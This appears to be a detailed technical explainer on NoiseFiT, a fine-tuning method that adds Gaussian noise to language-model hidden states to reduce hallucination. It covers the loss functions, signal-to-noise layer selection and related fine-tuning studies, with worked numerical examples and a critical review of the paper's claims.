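# Adding Gaussian noise to a language model's hidden states during fine-tuning to reduce hallucination

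## Hallucination, fine-tuning and noise inside the model

Some researchers try to make a language model fabricate less by adding Gaussian noise to its hidden states during fine-tuning. Hidden states are the intermediate values that the model computes between reading a question and producing an answer, and the noise consists of small random numbers added to them. The main proposal for text-only models is NoiseFiT (Noise-Augmented Fine-Tuning), which Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues present in *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025).

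A hallucination is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses a similarly broad definition and traces the causes to a model's data, its training and the way it generates text. Narrower definitions are also common. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) sorts research papers by what they count as hallucination. Some count only output that is unfaithful to a given source text, some count only errors that a model makes confidently, and some count any factual error. Two papers can therefore both report less hallucination even though they measured different things.

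The problem persists in the strongest models. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports a hallucination rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. The test's own page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines this rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals, so it is not the share of all answers that are false. For example, a model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 15 wrong and declines 15 would have a rate of 50%. Rates vary widely between models, and an earlier snapshot lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Greater factual knowledge does not guarantee a low rate, since only one model answered more of the questions correctly than GPT-6.2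 Astra did.

### From tokens to probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward step reworks each token's vector separately. The vector that a layer outputs for a token is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. In real models, it holds hundreds or thousands of numbers.

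The model uses the last hidden state to compute a logit, or raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", the hidden state has four numbers, (2, −1, 0.5, 1), and the vocabulary has three words, with vectors (1, 0, 2, 0) for Paris, (0, 0, 0, 2) for Lyon and (0, −1, 0, 0) for Rome. To get a word's logit, the model multiplies the hidden state by the word's vector, position by position, and adds up the products. The logits are 3 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 1 for Rome.

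The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. If zₖ is the logit of token k, its probability is

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

which here gives 66.5% for Paris, 24.5% for Lyon and 9.0% for Rome. Entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, measures how spread out these probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when all tokens are equally likely; here it is 0.83, using natural logarithms. Low entropy is no guarantee of truth, because a model can put 99% of its probability on a false name.

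To compare two sets of predictions, P and Q, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they separate. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over the tokens of the target text. If Paris is correct, the loss in the example is −log 0.665, or 0.41. Training makes small changes to the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes, to lower the loss.

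Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller set of examples, often prompts paired with the desired answers. Many researchers use Low-Rank Adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix holds about 4.2 million numbers. LoRA at rank 8 represents the change to that matrix as the product of two thin matrices that together hold 32,768 numbers, less than 1% as many as the full matrix. This saves memory but also restricts the kinds of change that training can make.

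Gaussian noise consists of random draws from a bell curve, in this case one centred on zero. Its standard deviation sets the typical size of a draw: about 68% of draws land within one standard deviation of zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, four draws might come out as 0.12, −0.05, −0.15 and 0.06. Adding them to the hidden state above changes everything downstream:

| | Clean pass (no noise) | Noisy pass |
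|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | (2, −1, 0.5, 1) | (2.12, −1.05, 0.35, 1.06) |
| Logits for Paris, Lyon, Rome | 3, 2, 1 | 2.82, 2.12, 1.05 |
| Probabilities | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 60.0%, 29.8%, 10.2% |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Cross-entropy loss if Paris is correct | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Paris still has the highest probability, but by a smaller margin. The KL divergence from the clean predictions to the noisy ones is about 0.009. This draw of noise happened to lower the probability of Paris, but another could have raised it.

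How much noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 matters depends on the size of the hidden state. It would barely change a hidden state whose numbers are in the tens, but it would be much larger than one whose numbers are around 0.01. A better measure is the relative perturbation, which is the length of the noise vector divided by the length of the hidden state. In the example, the lengths are 0.21 and 2.5, so the relative perturbation is about 8%.

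### How fine-tuning can raise fabrication

Extra training on correct answers can make a language model less accurate. The usual starting point for research on this effect is *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues. According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models learn examples containing new facts more slowly than examples that fit what they already store, and once they have learned the new facts, they may make more errors on the old ones.

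Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt that experiment to find a cause and a remedy. They asked a base model simple factual questions in 20 runs, each with a different random set of three worked examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and held out other highly known facts for testing. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning.

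In the first epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and held-out accuracy dropped by about 15 percentage points. The drop disappeared when Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training data, so the new facts caused it, not fine-tuning itself. The figures below are for Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters; the larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

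| Training | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning, known and unknown facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |
| Updating attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | within 1.5 points of plain fine-tuning | about 91% |

Updating only the attention weights protects the old facts because the model hardly learns the new ones. Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts while still protecting the old ones. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and froze a copy of it as a "teacher". They then continued training on all the facts, adding the KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the model's to the cross-entropy loss as a second penalty. With this method, held-out accuracy fell by only about 2 points from its peak.

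Penalties on the weights themselves did far worse, as did LoRA at every rank tested. Held-out accuracy with these methods was between 78% and 84%. NoiseFiT also trains through LoRA, so any protection it offers would have to come from something other than LoRA.

Self-distillation also helped with more ordinary data. Plain fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers, lowered held-out factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. An automated judge also preferred the self-distilled model's responses slightly more often (52.3% against 50.5%).

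Kaplan and colleagues studied why learning one fact can damage another by training a model on invented places assigned to real countries. Some places had name-like labels such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers. With a million invented places, the name-like labels lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. If the model had simply run out of room, accuracy should have fallen sharply in both cases. The damage also showed in the hidden states. For held-out places, the direction of the hidden state at a middle layer changed by about 11% when the model learned name-like labels, and by about 5% when it learned identifiers or when self-distillation was on.

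Their explanation treats the model as a memory in which similar subjects share storage, so that writing "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes Milan a little towards Greece. Under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of forgetting a stored fact is approximately

g( m / (η √(S/d)) )

where g is a decreasing function, m is the margin by which the correct answer's logit beats its nearest rival, η is the learning rate, S is the accumulated squared overlap between this subject and the new ones, and d is the number of dimensions. Facts with a thin margin go first. The account is qualitative and predicts which facts are more vulnerable, not exact rates.

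Kaplan and colleagues measured damage to facts that the model once had. A model can also learn to make things up about subjects it never had facts for. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning rewards confident guessing if the target answers contain claims that the base model cannot recall.

Their main remedy, Recall Rewrite, edits the training data. They took 3,468 prompts and answers written by volunteers and split each answer into individual claims. A stronger model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the base model, Qwen 3 with 4 billion parameters, answered each question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got an answer that implied it and no more than two got an answer that contradicted it. About 79% of factual claims counted as known. The stronger model then rewrote the answers to leave out the other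 factual claims, or replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained.

After plain fine-tuning on the original answers, evidence supported 36.0% of the claims the model made in biographies of 500 people. After Recall Rewrite, it supported 56.2%. On a more varied set of 500 subjects, the share rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. But the model also refused to write 252 of the biographies, up from 4, and the number of supported claims in the biographies fell from 5,061 to 2,561. The percentages imply that unsupported claims fell more sharply, from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, so the model did fabricate less. One of the headline scores rises from 34.1 to 76.4 on the biographies, but it overstates the improvement because it counts every refusal as fully supported.

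They also ran a more controlled test, varying how many of the factual claims in the training data were known while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. Evidence supported 51.8% of what the model said in biographies when all the claims were known, 39.5% when half were, and 39.1% when none were. The benefit therefore appeared only when every retained claim was known. The answers with only known claims were also somewhat longer, which the test did not control for.

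Together, these papers show that the content of the fine-tuning data matters a great deal, which complicates any test of a noise method. If the base model already answers the training questions reliably, plain fine-tuning should do little damage, so noise would have little to prevent.

### The hypothesis, and where noise can enter

Noisy fine-tuning trains a model to answer correctly while its hidden states are disturbed, which may make it rely less on fragile associations. An association is fragile if a small change in the hidden state is enough to change the top answer. In the worked example, noise cut the lead of Paris over Lyon from 1 to 0.70. If the lead had been 0.2, the same noise would have made Lyon the top answer. Training that penalises such errors should favour wider leads, and Kaplan and colleagues' memory model gives some independent reason to think that facts with wide leads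 are safer.

This is a hypothesis. Khadangi and colleagues state their aim more generally, as robustness against hallucinations. Noise may not help, because it carries no information about what is true. Training with it could leave a strongly learned falsehood unchanged or even reinforce it. Noise alone also doesn't teach a model to decline questions, which is how Recall Rewrite achieved much of its effect. Noise would most plausibly help with facts that the model recalls on some phrasings of a question and misses on others. Kaplan and colleagues left exactly those facts out of their main experiments, so their results provide little evidence about this case.

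Noise can be added to a model's input, for instance as misspelt or swapped words; to its embeddings, as in an earlier fine-tuning method called NEFTune; to the hidden states between layers, which is the subject of this report; or to its weights. The same amount of noise has different effects depending on where it is added. Noise in the embeddings passes through every layer, whereas noise added to a late hidden state affects only the few layers after it, and noise in a weight matrix disturbs every token that the matrix processes.

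## The NoiseFiT training procedure

NoiseFiT makes two changes to plain fine-tuning. It adds noise to the hidden states of some layers, and it adds two losses that grow when the noise changes the model's predictions. Khadangi and colleagues train a model as follows:

1. They run a batch of prompts and answers through the model without noise. This clean pass produces hidden states, predictions and the usual cross-entropy loss.
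2. They pick the layers that will receive noise, usually the three with the highest or the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a layer's activations with the change that noise causes in them.
3. They run the same batch through the model at least twice more, adding fresh noise to the chosen layers each time.
4. They compute the two extra losses. The soft loss compares a noisy pass's predictions with the clean ones, and the consistency loss compares the predictions of two noisy passes.
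5. They combine the three losses and change the trainable weights slightly to lower the total.

NoiseFiT adds noise only during training. The finished model runs ordinary forward passes, so it is no slower than a model trained with plain fine-tuning.

### How much noise each coordinate gets

For each coordinate (each number) of a hidden state, the trainer draws a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, multiplies it by the effective noise scale, and adds the result. The scale is a product of six factors:

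σ_eff = σ_base · α · g · MAD(h) · w(h) · η

- σ_base is the base noise standard deviation, which the experimenter sets.
- α is a scalar that the model can learn during training.
- g is a gate between 0 and 1. At 0 it switches the noise off, and at 1 it leaves the noise at full strength.
- MAD(h) is the median absolute deviation of the hidden state h. To find it, take the median of the coordinates, measure how far each coordinate lies from that median, and take the median of those distances.
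- w(h) = exp(−β · |h − median| / MAD(h)) is a weight that shrinks as a coordinate gets further from the median. The setting β controls how fast it shrinks.
- η = exp(H̄) is the uncertainty factor, where H̄ is the entropy of the model's next-token predictions, averaged over the tokens of the text.

Using the MAD scales the noise with the size of the activations. If every coordinate were ten times larger, the MAD and the noise would be ten times larger too, whereas noise with a fixed standard deviation would stay the same size.

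A standard deviation would also scale with the activations, but a single extreme value can inflate it. For example, a hidden state with the seven coordinates −1.5, −0.5, −0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 12 has a median of 0 and a MAD of 0.5. Its standard deviation is 4.3, almost entirely because of the 12.

Suppose that the base noise standard deviation is 0.1, that α, g and β are all 1, and that the mean entropy is 1 (in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give). The uncertainty factor is then 2.72, and the noise on each coordinate is:

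| Coordinate | Distance from the median, in MADs | Weight | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.136 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.091 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.075 |
| −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.050 |
| −1.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.007 |
| 12 | 24 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

So the noise falls mostly on coordinates near the median and leaves the largest ones nearly untouched. This probably makes training safer, because disturbing a few very large activations could wreck the model's output. But it also means the noise will hardly disturb a false answer that depends on an unusually large activation.

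The uncertainty factor is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy as the model's predictions. It is 1 if the model puts all its probability on a single token at every step, and 2 if it always splits the probability evenly between two tokens. For the earlier prompt about the capital of France, the factor is 2.3.

The factor therefore adds more noise when the model is uncertain. A model that confidently gives a false answer gets little noise, which is a drawback in a method meant to reduce hallucination, since confident errors are among the hardest to notice. Averaging reduces this problem somewhat, because all tokens in a text share one factor and a confident answer still gets extra noise if the model was unsure about other tokens. If the average includes the question's tokens, as the formula implies, much of the noise may reflect how hard the question's words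 are to predict, which has little to do with whether the model knows the answer.

The factor also tends to lower the noise during training, because the model's entropy falls as it learns the format and content of the answers. A drop in mean entropy from 2 to 0.5 would cut the factor from 7.4 to 1.6.

For cases without logits, Khadangi and colleagues give a second version of η, the exponential of the ratio of the hidden state's variance to the average variance. This ratio is about 1 for a typical hidden state, so the factor is about 2.7 whether or not the model is confident. The spread of the activations, which this version measures, is at best a rough proxy for uncertainty. The entropy version needs logits, which exist only at the end of a pass, so a trainer that uses it has to compute the entropy from a pass that has already finished.

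### How large the noise is overall

The relative perturbation, the noise's length as a share of the hidden state's, is simple to estimate if the coordinates follow a bell curve centred on zero. The MAD is then 0.67 times the standard deviation of the coordinates. With β at 1, the weights reduce the length of the noise vector by about half. With α and g also at 1,

relative perturbation ≈ 0.33 · σ_base · η

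| Base noise standard deviation | Mean entropy 0 | Mean entropy 1 | Mean entropy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 9.1% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 27% | 74% |

At the lowest setting, 0.001, the noise is not much larger than rounding error, because much of the training uses 16-bit numbers, which store a value to within about 0.05%. Any benefit at this setting would be hard to attribute to the noise. The highest setting, 0.3, could severely disturb an uncertain model.

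Real activations have heavier tails than a bell curve, so a few coordinates are far larger than the rest. This lowers the relative perturbation, because large coordinates add a lot to the length of the hidden state but get almost no noise. In the seven-coordinate example, the relative perturbation is 1.6%, compared with 9.1% in the table. Without the coordinate of 12, it would be 11%. The relative perturbation of the whole hidden state can therefore be small even when the noise is large relative to most of the coordinates.

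The estimates also depend on β and the starting value of α, neither of which the paper gives. The choice of β has a moderate effect. At a base of 0.1 and zero entropy, the relative perturbation would be 4.3% with β at 0.5 and 2.4% with β at 2. The starting value of α matters more because it multiplies every estimate. If α starts at 0.1, every figure in the table is ten times too high.

Training is unlikely to move α far from its starting value. AdamW, the algorithm that updates the weights, changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. With the learning rate and schedule that Khadangi and colleagues used, those changes could add up to only about 0.025 over 1,000 steps, unless α has its own learning rate. A larger learning rate might not help, because the two extra losses usually shrink when the noise does, so training might reduce the noise.

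### The three losses

The cross-entropy loss, L_ce, comes from the clean pass and works as in plain fine-tuning.

The soft loss compares a noisy pass with the clean pass:

L_soft = average over tokens of KL( softmax(z_clean / τ) ‖ softmax(z_noisy) )

Here z_clean and z_noisy are the logits of the two passes, and τ is a temperature. Dividing the clean logits by a τ above 1 makes the target probabilities more even, while a τ below 1 sharpens them.

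The paper leaves the temperature open, and it changes what the loss teaches. For the clean and noisy passes of the Paris example, three temperatures give these results:

| Temperature | Target for Paris, Lyon, Rome | Soft loss with the noise | Soft loss without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.180 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.009 | 0 |
| 2 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 0.036 | 0.067 |

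At a temperature of 1, the loss penalises only the change that the noise causes. At 2, it also pushes the model towards less confident predictions, and this particular noise lowers the loss because it makes the probabilities more even. At 0.5, it pushes the model towards more confidence in whatever it already prefers, true or false. The loss would push the model's confidence down or up in these two cases even without noise. Khadangi and colleagues have released their source code and training logs, and anyone trying to reproduce or interpret their results would need to take τ, β and the starting value of α from there.

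The consistency loss compares two noisy passes, each with its own random noise:

L_consistency = average over tokens of KL( softmax(z_noisy,1) ‖ softmax(z_noisy,2) )

Suppose a second draw of noise changes the hidden state from (2, −1, 0.5, 1) to (1.92, −0.90, 0.54, 0.89). The probabilities become 70.5%, 20.8% and 8.6%. The first draw lowered the probability of Paris and this one raised it, so the two noisy passes differ more from each other than the first differs from the clean pass. The consistency loss is 0.027.

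The final loss combines all three:

L_final = 0.5 · L_ce + 0.5 · L_soft + 0.1 · L_consistency

Khadangi and colleagues used these weights in every experiment. In the example, with a temperature of 1, the total loss is 0.211, of which cross-entropy contributes 0.204. The two noise losses make up only about 3%, but their influence on the model's weights could be larger, since updates depend on how steeply a loss changes, not on its size. They would also matter more as the cross-entropy loss falls, or with stronger noise.

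The final loss compares only the clean pass with the correct answer, and it trains the noisy passes to match the model's own clean predictions. This is weaker than training the model to answer correctly despite the noise, which is what the general idea of noisy fine-tuning suggests. If the clean pass prefers a wrong answer, the soft loss trains the noisy passes to prefer it too. Cross-entropy gradually corrects the clean predictions for questions in the training data, and the targets for the noisy passes move with them, but the procedure provides no such correction for other questions. NoiseFiT could therefore make the model's answers to those other questions steadier without making them more accurate.

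NoiseFiT's soft loss resembles Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation penalty, but it takes its targets from the current model rather than from a frozen earlier copy, as theirs did. If fine-tuning damages the model's recall of a fact, the targets for that fact change too, so the soft loss does nothing to restore it. Any protection would have to be indirect, for example through wider margins between the right answer and the alternatives.

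### Training data and settings

The training set consists of 832 short prompts with direct answers, on subjects such as literature, history, geography and science. Khadangi and colleagues generated them with xAI's language model Grok 3 and kept another 208 similar pairs for testing. They made the questions simple to make the effect of the training method easier to isolate, and expected language models to answer many of them easily.

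They trained five models on this set: Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and with 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion, Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model. A question that the Mistral model answers easily may involve facts that are new to the Qwen model, which has one-fourteenth as many parameters. Training on the same set could therefore expose the smaller model to the kind of new facts that damaged old ones in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. Becker and colleagues' argument about guessing would also apply more strongly to the smallest models, because more of the target answers would contain facts that they cannot recall.

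| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers with noise | 3 for most models; up to all layers for Mistral |
| Base noise standard deviation | 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1; also 0.3 in some benchmark results |
| Trainable weights | LoRA of rank 8 on the query and value projections |
| LoRA scaling and dropout | 16 and 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵, following a cosine schedule |
| Batch size | 4 per GPU, with 4 batches combined into each update |
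| Length of training | 5 epochs, at most 1,000 steps |
| Hardware | four Tesla V100 GPUs with 32 GB of memory each |

The query and value projections are weight matrices in the attention step. The queries help determine which other tokens a token draws information from, and the values determine what information it receives. The feed-forward steps get no LoRA correction.

Using LoRA on two attention matrices may have a similar effect to Kaplan and colleagues' attention-only training, which preserved old facts but taught the model almost no new ones. If so, there would be little damage to old facts for the noise to prevent. The evidence is indirect, though, because Kaplan and colleagues updated the attention weights directly, used different models and data, and found that LoRA did poorly.

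The frozen weights also limit how a model can adapt to noise. If the noise is added at a middle layer, later attention layers can learn to rely less on the noisy coordinates. If it is added to the output of the last layer, no trainable weights come after it, so training can only change the hidden state before the noise is added, for instance by moving it to where the most likely token has a larger margin over the others.

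LoRA dropout also adds some randomness during training by setting a random 5% of the inputs to the LoRA correction to zero. Even a clean pass therefore varies slightly from run to run. Plain fine-tuning with the same settings has this randomness too, so comparing it with NoiseFiT compares a little randomness with somewhat more.

The length of training is unclear. Khadangi and colleagues give an effective batch size of 16. With 832 examples, that makes 52 steps per epoch, or 260 steps over five epochs. But their learning-rate plot runs to 1,000 steps, which would be about 19 epochs. The difference could matter because the damage in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments came after the first epoch or two, and 19 epochs on a small training set would give it far more time to occur than five.

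### Compute cost

NoiseFiT used 61.3% of GPU memory on average, compared with 35.5% for plain fine-tuning. On a 32 GB GPU, that is about 19.6 GB instead of 11.4 GB, an increase of 73%. Some increase is expected because NoiseFiT has to keep the intermediate results of several passes at once. The trainer keeps these results until the weight update to work out how each weight affects the loss.

The other measurements barely differ. Average GPU utilization was 75.5% for NoiseFiT and 77.2% for plain fine-tuning, with standard deviations of about 20 points across runs. Average power use was 64.0% and 67.3%, also with a wide spread. Khadangi and colleagues take the slightly lower figures as a sign that NoiseFiT reduces the computational overhead of training.

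The figures don't support that conclusion, because none of the five GPU measurements in the comparison is training time. Utilization measures how busy a GPU is while it runs, not how long it runs. A GPU at 75% utilization for three hours does far more work than one at 77% for one hour.

NoiseFiT needs roughly three times as much computation per step as plain fine-tuning, plus whatever the layer selection requires. Plain fine-tuning runs one forward pass per batch to compute the predictions and one backward pass to work out how to change the weights. NoiseFiT runs a clean forward pass and at least two noisy ones, and the trainer has to work backwards through all of them. If a step also takes three times as long, the energy per step nearly triples, even with NoiseFiT's slightly lower power draw.

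An efficient program could avoid some of this extra computation by reusing results from the clean pass. Apart from LoRA dropout, a noisy pass is identical to the clean pass up to the first layer that receives noise, so the program would only need to recompute the later layers. The later the noise enters the model, the more computation this would save. Even three times the computation is manageable with 832 short examples and models of up to 7 billion parameters, but it would matter much more for a large model with a large training set.

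## How layers are chosen: measurements of signal and noise

NoiseFiT uses signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to choose which layers receive noise. A layer's SNR is high if noise changes its activations little relative to their size. Khadangi and colleagues regard high-SNR layers as robust and low-SNR layers as potentially under-regularized, meaning that earlier training may have left them too sensitive to small changes. They try noise in both kinds, so the rule does not predict which kind will benefit.

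### The ratio

The measurement compares a clean pass with noisy passes on the same batch. For layer ℓ,

S_ℓ = average of |h_clean|

N_ℓ = average of |h_noisy − h_clean|

SNR_ℓ = S_ℓ / (N_ℓ + ε)

The averages cover every coordinate of every token in the batch. The constant ε, for example 0.000001, only prevents division by zero. Here are two invented layers, each with a single token and four coordinates:

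| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean hidden state | (2, −1, 0.5, 1) | (8, −6, 3, 7) |
| Noisy hidden state | (2.12, −1.05, 0.35, 1.06) | (8.3, −6.5, 3.1, 6.7) |
| Signal, S | 1.125 | 6 |
| Noise, N | 0.095 | 0.3 |
| SNR | 11.8 | 20 |

The noise changes layer B about three times as much as layer A, but B's activations are more than five times as large, so B has the higher SNR. A method that selects one layer by SNR would pick B if it targets the highest value and A if it targets the lowest.

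The SNR is roughly the inverse of the relative perturbation, which is about 8% for layer A and 5% for layer B. A relative measure suits these models because their attention and feed-forward steps first rescale the hidden state to a standard size.

NoiseFiT scales its noise to a layer's activations, so their size mostly cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the coordinates are normally distributed and α, g and β are all 1, the noise added at any layer gives it an SNR of about 3.6 / (σ_base · η). This is about 13 when the base noise standard deviation, σ_base, is 0.1 and the mean entropy is 1. Differences in SNR between layers must therefore come from the shape of their activations, from noise from earlier layers, or from how each layer transforms that noise.

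The paper doesn't specify which layers receive noise during the measurement. Noise must enter near the start of the model, because the early layers have the lowest SNR in three of the five models. If only the late layers received noise, the early layers would barely change between the clean and noisy passes, and their SNR would be very high. Most likely, the trainer adds noise to every layer while measuring, then narrows the choice.

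### Measured profiles and the problem of depth

Khadangi and colleagues set k, the number of layers that receive noise, to 3 for four of the models, and tried 3, 6, 12 and all layers for Mistral. Their measurements show that SNR depends strongly on depth, but not in the same way in every model:

| Model | Number of layers | SNR from first layer to last | Highest-SNR layers | Lowest-SNR layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
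| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16 | rises | late | early |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 28 | rises | late | early |
| Mistral, 7B | 32 | rises | late | early |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 26 | falls | early | late |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 24 | stable with weak noise, falls with strong noise | early if noise is strong | late if noise is strong |

In the Llama and Mistral models, the layers with the highest SNR are roughly the last ones, and those with the lowest SNR are roughly the first. Choosing layers by SNR may just be an indirect way of choosing them by depth. Depth matters regardless of SNR because it determines how many trainable layers come after the noise. In Mistral, 29 layers follow the third layer and two follow the thirtieth.

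A run labeled "highest SNR" adds noise near the output in Llama but near the input in Gemma. In Qwen with weak noise, the layers' ratios are so similar that small fluctuations could determine which three layers the trainer picks.

Noise also accumulates from layer to layer, which makes the profiles harder to interpret. Suppose every layer adds independent noise equal to 1% of the hidden state's length, and the hidden state stays the same size. The total noise grows with the square root of the number of layers, so it reaches 2% after four layers and 4% after sixteen. The sixteenth layer would then have a quarter of the first layer's SNR, even if it were no more fragile.

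Khadangi and colleagues interpret Gemma's falling profile as a sign that deeper layers are more sensitive to noise, but accumulation could produce the same profile. They also observe that the profile falls more steeply when the noise is weaker. This could be a matter of scale, since a drop from 300 to 100 looks steeper on a plot than a drop from 30 to 10, although both are threefold.

The rising profiles are harder to explain. If activations grow with depth, noise from earlier layers becomes smaller relative to them, but the new noise NoiseFiT adds grows too, so growth alone could not lift the SNR above its value in the first layer. The later layers of Llama and Mistral may dampen noise, which would fit the description of them as robust. Or they may contain a few very large activations, which raise the average activation but barely change the MAD that sets the noise. In the seven-coordinate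 example used earlier to explain the MAD, the single value of 12 makes up 80% of the total absolute activation. A high SNR caused by such outliers would not show that the layer is robust.

Two controls could separate the effect of SNR from that of depth. One would add the same noise to three randomly chosen layers, and the other would compare layers at similar depths but with different SNRs. Khadangi and colleagues report neither. *NoiseFiT* (2026), an anonymous supplementary page for the paper, covers 39 configurations but includes no random-layer control. It labels the best configurations by number of layers, noise level and high or low SNR.

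The existing results don't settle whether depth or SNR determines which layers work best. In the four smaller models, the best factual score came from adding noise to the highest-SNR layers. These are late layers in Llama and early ones in Gemma, so depth alone doesn't fully explain the results. SNR alone doesn't either, because Mistral scored best with noise in its lowest-SNR layers.

The rule also leaves out the middle layers of some models. If Mistral's SNR rises steadily, its 12 highest-SNR layers are layers 21 to 32 and its 12 lowest are layers 1 to 12. Layers 13 to 20 then receive noise directly only in the runs that perturb every layer. In the two Llama models, where k is always 3, no run would add noise to the middle layers.

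### "Lowest SNR" does not mean "more noise"

Khadangi and colleagues sometimes treat the SNR label as a measure of how much noise the model receives. They describe low-SNR runs as having more noise relative to signal, and take Mistral's best result, which came from its lowest-SNR layers, as evidence that higher noise intensity helps. They suggest that a larger model can benefit from stronger noise, while smaller models need less.

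But the label "highest-SNR" or "lowest-SNR" only identifies which layers receive noise. The base noise standard deviation and the scaling formula set the strength of that noise, and both kinds of run can use the same base value. In the invented example, layer B has the higher SNR even though its noise is three times as large in absolute terms.

Noise in low-SNR layers could still have a larger effect on the predictions, for instance because it enters early and later layers amplify it. Testing this would require measuring how much the logits change in each kind of run. Comparing the highest-SNR and lowest-SNR runs provides little evidence about whether Mistral benefits from more noise. A fairer comparison would vary the base noise standard deviation and keep the layers fixed.

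### What training changed inside the models

Khadangi and colleagues also looked for lasting changes in the trained models, using six measurements. Sparsity is the share of activations at or near zero, and variance is how widely the activations spread. Logit entropy is the entropy of the next-token predictions. Attention entropy is higher when a token draws on more of the other tokens. The mean L2 norm is the average length of the hidden states, and the effective rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary.

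The table summarizes how the models trained with noise differed, mostly in comparison with the base models:

| Measurement | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | higher, mainly in middle layers | higher in middle and later layers | higher in early layers | similar | similar |
| Variance | lower | higher | lower in middle layers | similar | similar |
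| Logit entropy | lower median, wider spread | lower | higher | higher | lower |
| Attention entropy | higher | slightly higher in deep layers | similar | similar | slightly higher in deep layers |
| Length | lower in deep layers | similar | similar | higher in deep layers | similar |
| Effective rank | higher in later layers | similar | similar | higher in deep layers | similar |

No measurement changed in the same direction in all five models. Khadangi and colleagues describe the increases in sparsity and attention entropy as relatively consistent, but each appeared in only three models, and two of the three increases in attention entropy were slight. They suggest that sparser activations may be more robust because the model focuses on fewer, critical features, but none of the six measurements tests this. In Llama 1B, the increase in sparsity may partly reflect the decrease in length, because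 smaller activations are more likely to count as near zero.

Some of the changes also have little to do with noise, since variance in Llama 1B and Qwen fell after plain fine-tuning as well. The increase in Llama 1B's sparsity is better evidence that NoiseFiT had an effect, because plain fine-tuning lowered sparsity in that model. But NoiseFiT's two extra losses could have contributed to that increase.

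Mistral's logit entropy was lower after noisy training, which means its predictions became more confident. This fits poorly with one of the main explanations Khadangi and colleagues give, that strong noise helps Mistral by reducing its overconfidence in incorrect outputs. Entropy was also lower in Llama 3B, but it rose in Qwen and Gemma, where the explanation fits better.

Both could be true if Mistral became more confident when right and less confident when wrong. Checking this would require separate entropy figures for correct and incorrect answers, which the paper doesn't give. Their absence also weakens the paper's suggestion that lower and more varied entropy may indicate better calibration in Llama 1B. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy, so entropy alone cannot measure it. Fine-tuning on short, direct answers could also lower entropy without any noise, and in theory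 noise can push a model towards more confident predictions.

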